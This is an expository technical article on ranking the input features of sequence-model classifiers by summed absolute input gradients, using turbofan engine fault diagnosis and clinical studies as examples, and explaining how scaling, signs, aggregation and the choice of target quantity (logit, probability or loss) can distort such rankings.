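# Ranking the features that drive a sequence model by input gradients, and the limits of such rankings

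## Background: sequence models, discrete outputs and input gradients

Ranking by input gradients is used to find out which measurements a trained neural network relies on. It applies to sequence models, which are networks that take in several measured quantities over time and compute an output from them. The analyst picks one number in the output, calculates how steeply it would rise or fall with a slight change in each input value, and adds up the steepness for each measured quantity. The quantities with the largest totals rank highest and are usually interpreted as "driving" the output. The calculation takes little computation and requires no change to the network. Whether the ranking supports that interpretation depends on several intermediate steps.

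### The input table

Aircraft engines are a convenient running example. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes a small fleet of simulated jet engines that fly until they fail. The simulations use C-MAPSS, NASA's computer model of a large commercial turbofan, with flight conditions recorded on a real airliner. The dataset contains 17 measured quantities for every second of flight. Four describe the flight: altitude, Mach number, throttle position and the temperature at the fan inlet. The other thirteen are sensor readings such as fuel flow, shaft speeds, and temperatures and pressures at different points along the engine.

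One flight is a table with T rows, one per time step, and F columns, one per quantity. A feature here means a whole column, so the temperature behind the high-pressure turbine is one feature, however many seconds it covers. The entry for feature f at time t is x_tf. One engine in the fleet produced about 850,000 rows over 75 flights, so its average flight has about 11,300 rows and, with 17 columns, more than 190,000 numbers.

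In some of these engines the high-pressure turbine loses efficiency; in others the low-pressure turbine deteriorates as well. A model could take the table for one flight and return one of three classes: healthy, high-pressure turbine fault, or fault in both turbines. Published models do similar tasks. Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023), in *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines*, predicted which components would eventually fail, using a larger version of the dataset with seven failure modes. They first reduced each flight to 129 values, mostly summary statistics such as means and quartiles, so their model's input had no time axis. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) keeps the time axis and applies a convolutional network to sensor sequences from an older C-MAPSS collection.

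### How early rows reach the output

Sequence models differ mainly in the route by which a reading from early in the flight can affect the result at the end.

A recurrent network works through the table row by row and keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state. In the basic form given by Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, the update is

h_t = σ(W_in x_t + W_rec h_(t−1) + b)

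Here x_t is row t of the table, h_(t−1) is the previous hidden state, the two W's are weight matrices fixed by training, b is a constant offset, and σ is a function that squashes each entry into a limited range. A temperature spike in second 40 enters h_40. To affect a verdict at the end of the flight, it must persist through more than 11,000 further updates, each of which mixes in newer readings.

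The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network designed to help information survive over many steps. It carries a second list of numbers, the cell state, and regulates it with gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, the input gate multiplies the new content, and the sum of the two products becomes the next cell state. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, about 37% of a stored value remains after 100 steps, compared with about 90% at 0.999.

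Convolutional networks slide a short block of weights, the kernel, along the time axis, so each result depends on a few neighbouring rows and no running state is kept. If the kernel spans three rows, a second layer covers five rows of the original table and a third covers seven. At that rate, spanning an average flight would take more than 5,600 layers. Temporal convolutional networks need far fewer because they use dilation, which means that kernels in the higher layers skip rows. When the spacing doubles with each layer, 13 layers are enough. Many classifiers also average the top layer over all time steps, which gives every stretch of the flight an equally short path to the output.

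Transformers connect distant rows directly. For each row, the network computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one row's query with the keys of all rows, converts the matches into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. This operation, called attention, lets second 40 influence the last second in a single layer. Attention ignores the order of the rows, so designers add a code for position. It also compares every row with every other, which for the average flight means about 128 million pairs. *A new rotating machinery fault diagnosis method* (2021) applies a transformer to vibration signals and reduces the number of pairs by cutting a signal of 2,048 readings into 256 pieces of eight. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, describe recurrent networks that also use attention, replacing the last hidden state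 with an attention-weighted sum of all the hidden states.

### Logits, softmax and the reported class

Whatever the architecture, a classifier's last layer usually produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

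Suppose the engine model returns logits of 2 for the high-pressure turbine fault, 1 for the fault in both turbines and 0 for healthy. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the system reports the first class because it has the highest probability. Softmax preserves order, so picking the highest logit gives the same answer. Cohen and colleagues instead used a separate yes-or-no output for each of five engine components, since several can fail together.

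The reported class can't be used to measure slopes because it changes only in jumps. If the healthy logit rises from 0 to 0.5 in the example, the probabilities shift but the reported class stays the same until another class's logit becomes the largest. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Analysts instead differentiate a related continuous quantity, called the target quantity. This may be the logit of the reported class, the difference between two logits, a probability, or the loss, which is the error measure that training is designed to reduce.

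Some models give one output for the whole sequence, as the engine classifier does with one class per flight. Others give one output per time step, such as a controller that picks an action every second or a monitor that updates its fault class during the flight. A per-step model of the same flight would have about 11,300 outputs with three logits each, and the analyst would have to choose which logit to differentiate, or add several together first. If the model is causal, meaning that no output depends on later rows, the output at second 500 has a slope of exactly zero with respect to every input after second 500.

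### Slopes for every input in one backward pass

A derivative is a local slope, the rate at which one quantity changes per unit of change in another, for very small changes. For example, the function x² has slope 2 at x = 1. Increasing x by 0.01 raises the function by 0.0201, close to the 0.02 that the slope gives, but increasing x by 1 raises it by 3, when the slope gives 2. When a function has many inputs, the partial derivative is the slope for one of them with the others held fixed. The input gradient contains the partial derivative of the target quantity for each input entry x_tf, so it has the same T by F shape as the input.

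An obvious way to fill in that table is to change each entry slightly in turn, rerun the model, and measure how far the target quantity moves. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, notes that this takes n + 1 runs for n inputs, or more than 190,000 for a single flight. The method is also inexact, because a tiny change amplifies rounding error and a larger one no longer measures the local slope.

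Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass. The model first runs forwards on the flight and stores its intermediate values. Backpropagation then works backwards from the target quantity, whose slope with respect to itself is 1. For each intermediate value, it looks at every value computed directly from it, multiplies the slope already found for that later value by the local slope of the step connecting the two, and adds up the products. This is the chain rule, ordered so that no calculation is repeated. According to Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, the full gradient often takes four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once, regardless of how many inputs there are. The drawback is memory use, which can grow in proportion to the number of operations in the forward run, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015)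 explains.

In a recurrent network the backward pass runs through the time steps in reverse, hence the name backpropagation through time. A toy network with two features, a and b, three time steps and no squashing function shows the mechanics. Let the hidden state follow

h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + 2a_t − b_t

and let the target quantity be 3h_3. Its slope with respect to h_3 is 3. Since h_2 enters h_3 with weight 0.5, the slope for h_2 is 1.5, and for h_1 it is 0.75. Multiplying each of these by the weights on the inputs, 2 and −1, gives the whole input gradient.

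| Time step | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 |

A real recurrent network uses matrices instead of the single weights, and each backward step also multiplies by the slope of the squashing function at that point. The same rule applies to convolutional networks and transformers, but the gradient passes through different connections.

In training, backpropagation computes the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, and the training procedure uses them to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and backpropagation computes slopes with respect to the input data. Zhao and colleagues define the importance of an input as the absolute value of its slope. Ranking whole features also requires adding those absolute values down each column.

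### Faithfulness and plausibility

A list of top features can be faithful, plausible or both. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people.

In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers that detect faults in rolling bearings learn the signs of a fault or only recognise individual bearings. They simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, and gave each sample 51 features. Three features carried a weak but genuine sign of a fault. Each of the other 48 strongly marked one particular bearing and had nothing to do with faults as such. The best achievable accuracy from the three genuine features alone is 90.30%. A logistic regression, a simple linear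 classifier, scored higher than this when the test samples came from the same bearings as the training samples, which it can only have done by using the features that identify individual bearings.

If someone ranked the 51 features for that classifier, a list headed by the three fault signals would misdescribe the model, yet it would look right to any maintenance engineer. The engineer would take a list headed by identity markers for a mistake, although it would be more accurate. The simulation is artificial, but the conditions for the problem are common. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 bearing-diagnosis papers from 2025 and found that 17 split their data in ways that can put the same bearing in both training and test sets. The remaining paper did not describe its split.

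For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that explanations will probably never be perfectly faithful. Researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

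### The inference in five premises

Suppose the engine model outputs a diagnosis of a high-pressure turbine fault, and the temperature behind that turbine has the largest summed gradient of the 17 features. Concluding from this that the temperature drove the diagnosis requires roughly five premises.

1. The differentiated quantity stands for the discrete output. The engineer's question is why the model reported this class and not another, while the slopes belong to a logit, a probability or some other continuous number. The premise is that whatever moves this number is also what settles the class.

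2. A local slope stands for the effect of a realistic change. Slopes describe tiny changes around the readings of this one flight, whereas a worn turbine may shift a temperature by many degrees. The premise is that features with steep slopes are also the ones whose realistic changes have large effects. (Integrated gradients, a related method, averages slopes along a path between two inputs instead of relying on a single point.)

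3. Summing magnitudes over time keeps what matters. Each feature starts with about 11,300 signed slopes per flight and ends with a single positive total. The premise is that a ranking can do without the signs, the timing and the order.

4. Features can be varied one at a time. Each partial derivative holds all other entries of the table fixed, including the same sensor's readings a second earlier and a second later. The premise is that such separate changes are meaningful and that their effects can be credited to separate features. Jacovi and Goldberg find a close relative behind many explanation methods, which they call the linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

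5. What the model is sensitive to is what drives its output, and perhaps what drives the real system too. There are two claims here. One is about the classifier, namely that the temperature readings are the reason for its verdict. The more ambitious one is about the engine, namely that this temperature has a part in the physical failure or at least reliably reveals it.

*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), a study of how language models process many items in one prompt, multiplies each input by its gradient, takes magnitudes and aggregates them within each item. The target is the model's choice between two candidate labels. The study presents the resulting profile as "descriptive rather than causal evidence", so it does not rely on the fifth premise.

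## How absolute gradients are summed over time into a ranking

To compare whole features, analysts reduce each column of slopes from the backward pass to a single number. The summed-gradient score of feature f is

S_f = Σ_t |∂y/∂x_tf|

Here y is the target quantity, x_tf is the reading of feature f at time step t, the vertical bars remove the sign, and the sum runs over all T time steps. With N examples, such as N flights, analysts usually average the scores:

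average S_f = (S_f in example 1 + … + S_f in example N) / N

The whole procedure, from trained model to ranked list, has seven steps.

1. Train the model and freeze its weights.
2. Choose the examples, usually ones that played no part in training.
3. Choose the target quantity, for instance the logit of the reported class.
4. Run the model forwards on one example, then backwards from the target quantity. This gives a T by F table of slopes.
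5. Replace every slope with its absolute value and add up each column.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other examples and average each feature's scores.
7. Sort the features from the largest average to the smallest.

Each example needs one backward pass per target quantity. An engine classifier with three classes needs one pass for the logit of the reported class, or three for all the logits. A model that gives three logits for every second of an average flight would need about 34,000 passes for all of them. Summing the outputs first cuts this to one pass, but gradients from different outputs can then cancel before step 5 removes their signs.

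### From feature selection to recurrent networks

The score began as a way to decide which inputs to discard. In 1990 Ruck, Rogers and Kabrisky proposed a saliency measure for small feedforward networks, which have no running state. They considered an input important if a small change in it strongly changed the network's outputs. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a later survey, contrasts such derivative-based measures with measures based on the size of the weights leading out of each input. Unlike the derivatives, these weights are the same for every example.

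Ecologists used partial derivatives to find which environmental variables mattered in their neural networks. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared this method with others in 2003. The ecological version sums squared derivatives, which gives steep slopes more influence than summing absolute values does.

Baehrens and colleagues (2010) explained single decisions with the gradient of the class probability at the example in question. For deep image networks, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) backpropagated a class score to the pixels, took the absolute values of the gradients, and kept the largest of the three colour-channel values at each pixel. These lines of work had little contact with each other. As late as 2016, Hechtlinger reported in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* finding no earlier example of input derivatives used for interpretation.

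Researchers then applied the method to recurrent networks. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, used it on an LSTM that classifies single heartbeats into four types. Their input was one electrical signal with 216 time steps, so the gradients could rank time steps but not features. They compared the results with those of methods that delete parts of the signal, and concluded that the gradient is a bad approximation for LSTMs. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, used input gradients on a recurrent model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying from many laboratory results and vital signs.

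### Two recent uses

In *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features*, Hsu, Jhu and colleagues (2025) built a model for the emergency department of National Taiwan University Hospital. It predicts whether a discharged patient will return within three days and then need intensive care, need emergency surgery or suffer a cardiac arrest. A temporal convolutional network processes six vital signs over 24 hourly steps, and a transformer processes 19 static features such as age and triage level.

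For each patient in the test set, the team backpropagated from the model's output to the vital signs, averaged the absolute gradients over the 24 steps, and then averaged over patients. Heart rate ranked first and systolic blood pressure second. The team also ranked the vital signs for one high-risk patient, whose predicted probability was 0.63. Heart rate again ranked first, but diastolic pressure and oxygen saturation came next.

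The second study concerns nanobodies, small antibody fragments that attach to their targets mainly through three loops. In *Adaptive Disorder as the Hallmark of Nanobodies Antigen-Binding Loops*, Bagordo, Trèves and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network to label each amino acid in a nanobody as part of one of these loops or of the remaining body. The network first converts each amino acid into 64 numbers, called an embedding. The team differentiated with respect to these numbers because amino acids are discrete categories, and a gradient can only be taken with respect to continuous values.

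They took the slopes of the predicted class's probability at one output position and averaged the 64 absolute values at each input position. They repeated this for every output position and averaged the results separately for each class. The nanobody score therefore has a value for each input position, averaged over the 64 columns, whereas the emergency-department score is averaged over time and has a value for each column.

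For each loop, the highest scores lay mostly inside the loop. Bagordo and colleagues also found that high-scoring positions have weaker energetic ties to the rest of the protein, and they take this as evidence that the network has learned how flexible the loops are. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compared high-scoring positions inside the predicted loop with low-scoring positions outside it, and they had already found that loops have weaker ties than the body of the protein. The difference would appear even if the gradients reflected only the loop's location.

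### A worked example

A small model with three features and three time steps shows what the sum keeps and what it loses. The hidden state starts at zero and follows

h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + 2a_t + b_t

The target quantity is a logit that also responds directly to the third feature:

logit = h_3 + c_3 − c_2

Features a and b accumulate in the hidden state, and each earlier step counts half as much as the one after it. For feature c, only the change between the second and third steps matters. The slopes are as follows.

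| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Time step 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Time step 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Signed sum | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Largest absolute value | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The summed-gradient ranking is a, c, b. Suppose c never changes in the data. Then c_3 − c_2 is always zero, so c has never affected the model's output. It still scores 2 and ranks above b, which does affect the output. This happens because the slopes measure how the logit would respond to a change in a single reading of c, regardless of whether such changes occur.

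### Units and scaling

Suppose a is a pressure measured in kilopascals, and we switch to hectopascals, which makes every value ten times larger. To keep the same outputs, the model needs a weight of 0.2 on a instead of 2. The three slopes for a shrink to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and its score falls from 3.5 to 0.35. Feature a drops from first place to last, although neither the pressures nor the model's outputs have changed.

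A gradient measures the change in output per unit of input. A raw ranking of engine sensors therefore compares the effects of one degree, one kilopascal and one revolution per minute, though there is no reason to treat these as equal steps.

The usual remedy is to multiply each score by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how widely its readings vary, giving a score in units of the logit per standard deviation. If feature a has a standard deviation of 1 kilopascal, its scaled score is 3.5 × 1 = 3.5. In hectopascals, the scaled score is the same, 0.35 × 10 = 3.5. Standardising the inputs before training, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, builds the same factor into the slopes.

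Scaling can also change the order. If the standard deviations of a, b and c are 1, 4 and 0.5, the scaled scores are 3.5, 7 and 1. Feature b now ranks first because its readings vary most.

Any feature that is constant throughout the dataset, including c if it always has the same value, has a standard deviation of zero and therefore a scaled score of zero. But if c is 0 throughout half of the flights and 10 throughout the other half, its standard deviation is 5 and its scaled score is 10, the highest of the three. It gets this score even though it still never changes during a flight and has no effect.

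The choice of data for the standard deviation matters too. Over a whole flight, engine readings vary mainly because the aircraft climbs, cruises and descends, while a worn turbine may shift a temperature only slightly. A standard deviation computed over all rows therefore mostly measures differences between phases of flight. *LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scales each feature to run from 0 to 1 before averaging absolute gradients over aircraft sensor records. This scaling uses the feature's full range instead of its standard deviation, so one faulty spike can raise the feature's score.

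Hsu and colleagues describe three steps for preparing the vital signs: averaging within each hour, fixing the length at 24 steps, and filling gaps. None of these steps puts heart rate and temperature on a common scale, and they mention standardising only the fixed facts about each patient. If the vital signs entered the model in their original units, the ranking compares the model's sensitivity to heart rate per beat per minute with its sensitivity to temperature per degree Celsius.

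The study also ranks the fixed facts, but by attention weights, which share no unit with gradients. It still concludes from the importance analysis that the vital-sign branch contributes more than the fixed-fact branch. But when the team removed each branch in turn, performance fell further without the fixed facts. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model picks out rare cases, fell from 0.094 to 0.039 without the fixed facts and to 0.074 without the vital signs.

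### What the signs contain

Absolute and signed sums correspond to different changes in the input. If every reading of a feature can move up or down by at most a tiny amount ε, the largest possible change in the target quantity is ε times the absolute sum. It occurs when each reading moves by ε in the direction that increases the target quantity. For c, that means a lower reading at step 2 and a higher one at step 3.

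The signed sum gives the response when all readings move by ε in the same direction, as they would if a sensor developed a constant offset. This response is zero for c. An engineer worried about calibration would therefore want the signed sum, but the absolute sum better shows that the model reacts to sudden jumps in c.

Researchers usually take the absolute value of each gradient before summing over time, so that positive and negative gradients don't cancel. In *Learning brain dynamics for decoding and predicting individual differences* (2021), Misra, Surampudi and colleagues trained a recurrent network to identify which of 15 film clips a person was watching, using the activity of 300 brain regions. They took absolute values because a rise and a fall in a region's activity could be equally important to the classification.

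For each participant, they standardised the slopes before taking their absolute values, which is an unusual order. A region with a slope of zero can therefore get a positive score. If the mean slope is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a region with a slope of zero scores 2, and a region with a slope of 0.2 scores zero. The effect is small if the slopes average close to zero.

Signed averages can work well when a model is nearly linear. Hechtlinger trained a network with two hidden layers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using only the presence or absence of each word. The signed slopes, averaged over 25,000 test reviews, were highest for "excellent" (0.096) and lowest for "worst" (−0.160). A rule that added up these averages for the words in a review gave the same answer as the network for 24,907 reviews, about 99.6%. The slopes must have varied little between reviews,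 so averaging them discarded little information.

Averaging signed gradients can hide a feature's influence even when the model only multiplies two inputs. If the output is u × v, the slope for u equals v. When v is +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, the signed average for u is zero and the absolute average is 1, although u affects every output.

Taking absolute values discards the gradients' signs, so a high score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Hsu and colleagues note that their high-risk patient had a heart rate of 90 to 100 beats per minute throughout the stay. They say this fits the importance analysis and suggests a link between persistently high heart rates and high-risk revisits. The absolute gradients can't support that link, because heart rate would also rank first if the model lowered its risk estimate whenever heart rate rose.

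### Sum, mean or maximum

For a single example, the mean over time is the sum divided by T. T is the same for every feature, so the mean and the sum give the same ranking. The maximum can give a different ranking because it keeps only each feature's largest absolute gradient. In the worked example, b and c tie at 1 under the maximum.

The difference grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose one feature has a slope of 0.001 at every second of an average flight of 11,300 seconds, while another has a slope of 5 at a single second and zero elsewhere. The sums are 11.3 and 5, so the first feature ranks higher. The second ranks higher if we use the maximum instead, because its largest slope is 5,000 times greater. Summing over many steps can therefore rank a feature highly for a small but constant sensitivity, while taking the maximum can do so because of a single outlier.

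Neither number shows when a feature mattered. In the film-clip model, the slopes for several brain regions started relatively high and declined over the first minute, but any total hides this pattern. Hardt and colleagues keep some of the timing. To explain why a patient's risk rose between two moments, they give zero weight to everything outside that interval, because they assume a doctor mainly needs to know about recent events.

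When sequences differ in length, using the sum over time instead of the mean can change the final ranking. An example is two flights of different lengths and two features, p and q, whose absolute gradients stay constant during each flight.

| | Length | Slope of p | Slope of q | Sum for p | Sum for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flight | 100 steps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| Long flight | 1,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.015 | 10 | 15 |

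Averaging the per-sequence sums gives 6 for feature p and 8 for feature q, so q ranks first. Averaging the per-sequence means gives 0.015 for p and 0.0125 for q, so p ranks first. The rankings differ because long sequences can dominate the sums but count the same as short ones in the means.

Padding complicates this further. Many models need inputs of equal length, so their designers pad short sequences with artificial values. In the emergency-department data, the median patient had two hours of vital signs, which leaves 22 of the 24 steps to pad. The mean absolute gradient is taken over all 24. If the model's output depends on the padded values, their gradients count toward the score even though nothing was measured at those steps. If it doesn't, the gradients from the two measured steps are averaged with 22 zeros, and patients with short stays count for less in the overall average. The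 model also multiplies the combined output of its two branches by a weight based on the length of stay, which further changes the size of each patient's gradients.

Gaps within a sequence have a similar effect. Hardt and colleagues enter a zero whenever a laboratory test was not taken, along with a marker that the result is missing. The gradient at that zero can still be nonzero, so a plain sum over time would count the model's sensitivity to results that don't exist.

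### Averaging over examples

Averaging over examples favours features that matter a little in every example over features that matter a lot in a few. Suppose one sensor scores 50 in one flight out of 100 and zero in the rest, while another scores 1 in all of them. Their averages are 0.5 and 1, so the second sensor ranks higher, even though the first scores 50 times as high in that one flight. If that flight is the only one with a rare fault, the sensor that a mechanic would most want to know about ranks below the other.

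High-risk revisits are rare in this way. They make up 275 of the 252,171 records from 2016 to 2019, so an average over all patients mostly describes how the model treats people who did not have one. Averaging separately for each class would show whether the order changes for high-risk patients. The study reports one patient's ranking, which differs from the overall list in second place, but one patient is not enough to establish whether the order changes for the class.

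Results from Ruck's measure can depend heavily on the type of average. In *Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use* (2015), Estepp and Christensen trained networks to tell whether a person was doing an easy or a difficult version of a simulated flying task. The 37 input features came from brain waves, eye movements and heartbeats. They trained ten networks for each of 20 people, which produced 200 sets of saliency values.

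They summarised the saliencies in two ways. First, they converted each network's saliencies into shares of its total and averaged the shares across networks. Blink rate had the largest average share, 6.6%, compared with 2.7% if every feature had an equal share. Second, they ranked the features within each network and averaged the ranks. The interval between heartbeats came first, with an average rank of 11.65. It was the only feature in the top five by both methods, and blink rate was not in the top five by average rank.

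Blink rate probably had a very large share in some networks and an ordinary one in many others. The average ranks also indicate that the networks agreed little. The features in second to fifth place had average ranks between 17.3 and 18.4, while random ordering would give every feature an average of 19. Readers can't see this disagreement in a published top five unless the spread is reported with it.

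### Gradient times input

A related method multiplies each slope by the reading at that point before summing. It is easy to confuse with summing absolute gradients because both start from the same backward pass. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby motivate the plain gradient with a linear approximation of the class score around one input, and conclude that the size of each slope determines the importance of the corresponding reading. But in that approximation each slope multiplies a reading, so how much a reading adds to the score depends on both the slope and the reading's value.

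Suppose in the worked example a is 1, b is 4 and c is 5 at every step. Multiplying each slope by its reading and adding the products over time, with signs kept, gives 3.5 for a, 7 for b and 0 for c. These add up to the logit, 10.5, because the model is linear and has no constant term. Feature c correctly gets 0 because its −5 at step 2 cancels its +5 at step 3. If the analyst drops the signs before adding, c gets 10 and moves to the top of the ranking.

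A summed gradient describes how strongly the output would respond to changes in the readings, whereas gradient times input describes how much of the output the readings account for, compared with readings of zero. If a laboratory test was never run and is entered as zero, its product is therefore zero, even when its gradient is large.

A change of measurement scale also affects the two methods differently. Switching a pressure feature from kilopascals to hectopascals multiplies its readings by ten and divides its slopes by ten, so its summed gradient falls by a factor of ten while the products of slope and reading stay the same. Moving the zero point changes the products but not the summed gradient. With a slope of 0.1 per degree, a reading of 20 °C gives a product of 2, while the same temperature in kelvins, about 293, gives 29.3. The slope does not change because a kelvin and a degree Celsius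 are the same size.

Gradient times input needs zero to be a meaningful reference point. After standardisation, zero is the average reading, so an average temperature gets no credit even if the model depends heavily on it. In their version of integrated gradients, Hardt and colleagues choose a more useful reference point, the patient's last result before the period they want to explain. They multiply the averaged gradients by the difference between the new result and that earlier one.

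## Which quantity is differentiated: logit, probability or loss

The first assumption behind a gradient ranking is that the features that affect the differentiated quantity also determine the predicted class. The predicted class has no usable gradient, so analysts must differentiate a continuous quantity instead, such as a logit, probability or loss. Their choice can change the order of the features within a single example and how much each example counts in the average.

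### The candidates

Let c be the class that the model reports and y the true label. The usual target quantities are:

- the logit of the reported class, z_c
- the difference between two logits, z_c − z_j, where j is another class
- the probability of the reported class, p_c
- the logarithm of that probability, log p_c
- the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, in which analysts sometimes replace the true label with the reported class

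Suppose the engine model again returns logits of 2 for the high-pressure turbine fault, 1 for the fault in both turbines and 0 for healthy. The table gives invented slopes with respect to one reading of each of three features. The first three rows give the slopes of the logits, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Target quantity | Altitude | High-pressure turbine temperature | Low-pressure turbine temperature |
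|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, high-pressure fault | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit, both faults | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Logit, healthy | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| High-pressure fault minus both faults | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| High-pressure fault minus healthy | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Log-probability, high-pressure fault | 0 | 0.51 | −0.49 |
| Probability, high-pressure fault | 0 | 0.34 | −0.33 |

Altitude ranks first by the gradient of the reported class's logit. But it raises all three logits equally, so a small change in altitude leaves every probability unchanged. The gradient of a single logit measures only how a feature affects that class's score. The low-pressure temperature therefore gets a slope of zero, although raising it makes the diagnosis of two faults more likely. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that attributing logits similarly misses components inside language models that work by suppressing an answer.

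A logit difference suits the question of why the model reported one class and not another. The low-pressure temperature matters most for the choice between one fault and two, and the high-pressure temperature for the choice between a fault and a healthy engine. Logit differences are also the candidates most closely tied to the discrete output, because the reported class changes exactly when its logit minus another class's logit falls below zero. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranks internal features of a language model by the mean absolute gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits, and counts an answer as flipped when that difference changes sign.

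With more than two classes, the analyst must choose which class to compare against, and the runner-up isn't always the right one. If the slopes in the table stayed constant, lowering the high-pressure temperature by 0.67 units would make the healthy logit equal to the high-pressure fault logit, while the logit for the "both faults" class would still be lower. Any further decrease would switch the diagnosis to healthy, which started in third place.

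The probability and its logarithm both measure the reported class against all the others, so they are suited to finding what would change the model's confidence. On any one example, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability p_c, here 0.67, so both give the same ranking. The loss computed with the reported class is the negative log-probability, and it gives the same scores as the log-probability.

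The gradient of the loss with the true label shows which input changes would increase the model's error. This loss is the same as the loss with the reported class if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the gradient concerns a class it did not report. If the flight in the table had actually been healthy, the absolute slope for the high-pressure temperature would be 2.49 instead of 0.51. This gradient is therefore more useful for finding what the model's errors depend on than for explaining why it gave its answer. Wei and colleagues use loss gradients to select sensors but gradients of the class output to explain diagnoses.

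### The cross-entropy gradient

The cross-entropy loss can be written in terms of the logits:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Differentiating the logarithm gives each class's exponential divided by the total, which is its softmax probability, times the slope of its logit. The gradient with respect to an input x is therefore

∂L/∂x = Σ_k (p_k − 1[k = y]) ∂z_k/∂x

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. For the engine flight, if the high-pressure fault is the true label, the weights on the three logit gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to zero. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same formula and point out that the gradient of one logit can't capture an input's whole effect on the loss, whereas the gradient of one probability can.

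With two classes, the other class has probability 1 − p_y, and the sum simplifies to

∂L/∂x = −(1 − p_y) ∂(z_y − z_other)/∂x

The loss gradient is the gradient of the logit difference, reduced by a factor that depends on the model's confidence. At a probability of 0.99 the loss gradient is 100 times smaller, and at 0.9999, 10,000 times smaller. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that the same factor applies with any number of classes if the log-odds, log[p_y / (1 − p_y)], replace the logit difference. For the gradient of the probability itself, the factor in the two-class case is p_y(1 − p_y), which is also close to zero for confident predictions, a case of saturation.

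### How the choice reverses a ranking

The factor is the same for every feature in an example, so it can't change their ranking within it. It matters when an analyst adds or averages feature scores across examples. Suppose a two-class model classifies two examples correctly, but is almost certain about example A and unsure about example B.

| | Probability of true class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
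| Logit-difference gradient, example A | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |
| Logit-difference gradient, example B | 0.60 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of logit-difference gradients | | 5 | 3 |
| Loss gradient, example A | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Loss gradient, example B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Sum of loss gradients | | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Feature 1 ranks first by logit difference and feature 2 by loss. Probability also ranks feature 2 first, with a score of 0.49 against 0.28 for feature 1. The logit-difference and loss calculations are both correct, but they weight the examples very differently. Example A supplies 5 of the 8 units in the logit-difference total and only 0.05 of the 1.25 units in the loss total.

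Feature 1 would rank first by loss only if there were at least 14 examples like A for each example like B, or 134 if the model gave the true class in A a probability of 0.999. A ranking by loss gradients on a well-trained classifier can therefore mainly reflect the few cases near the decision boundary. This may suit an engineer looking for the readings behind borderline diagnoses, but it is a poor summary of how the model handles a typical flight.

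Wrong labels have the opposite effect. If example A were mislabelled, its factor would rise from 0.01 to 0.99. Feature 1 would then lead by 4.36 to 1.79, and example A would count as much as 99 correctly labelled examples. Using the reported class instead of the true label avoids this.

Another remedy is to divide each example's scores by their total before averaging. In the two-class case, the logit difference, the probability and the loss then give the same result, here 57% for feature 1 and 43% for feature 2. This weights every example equally, including those in which the model's output barely changes with any feature.

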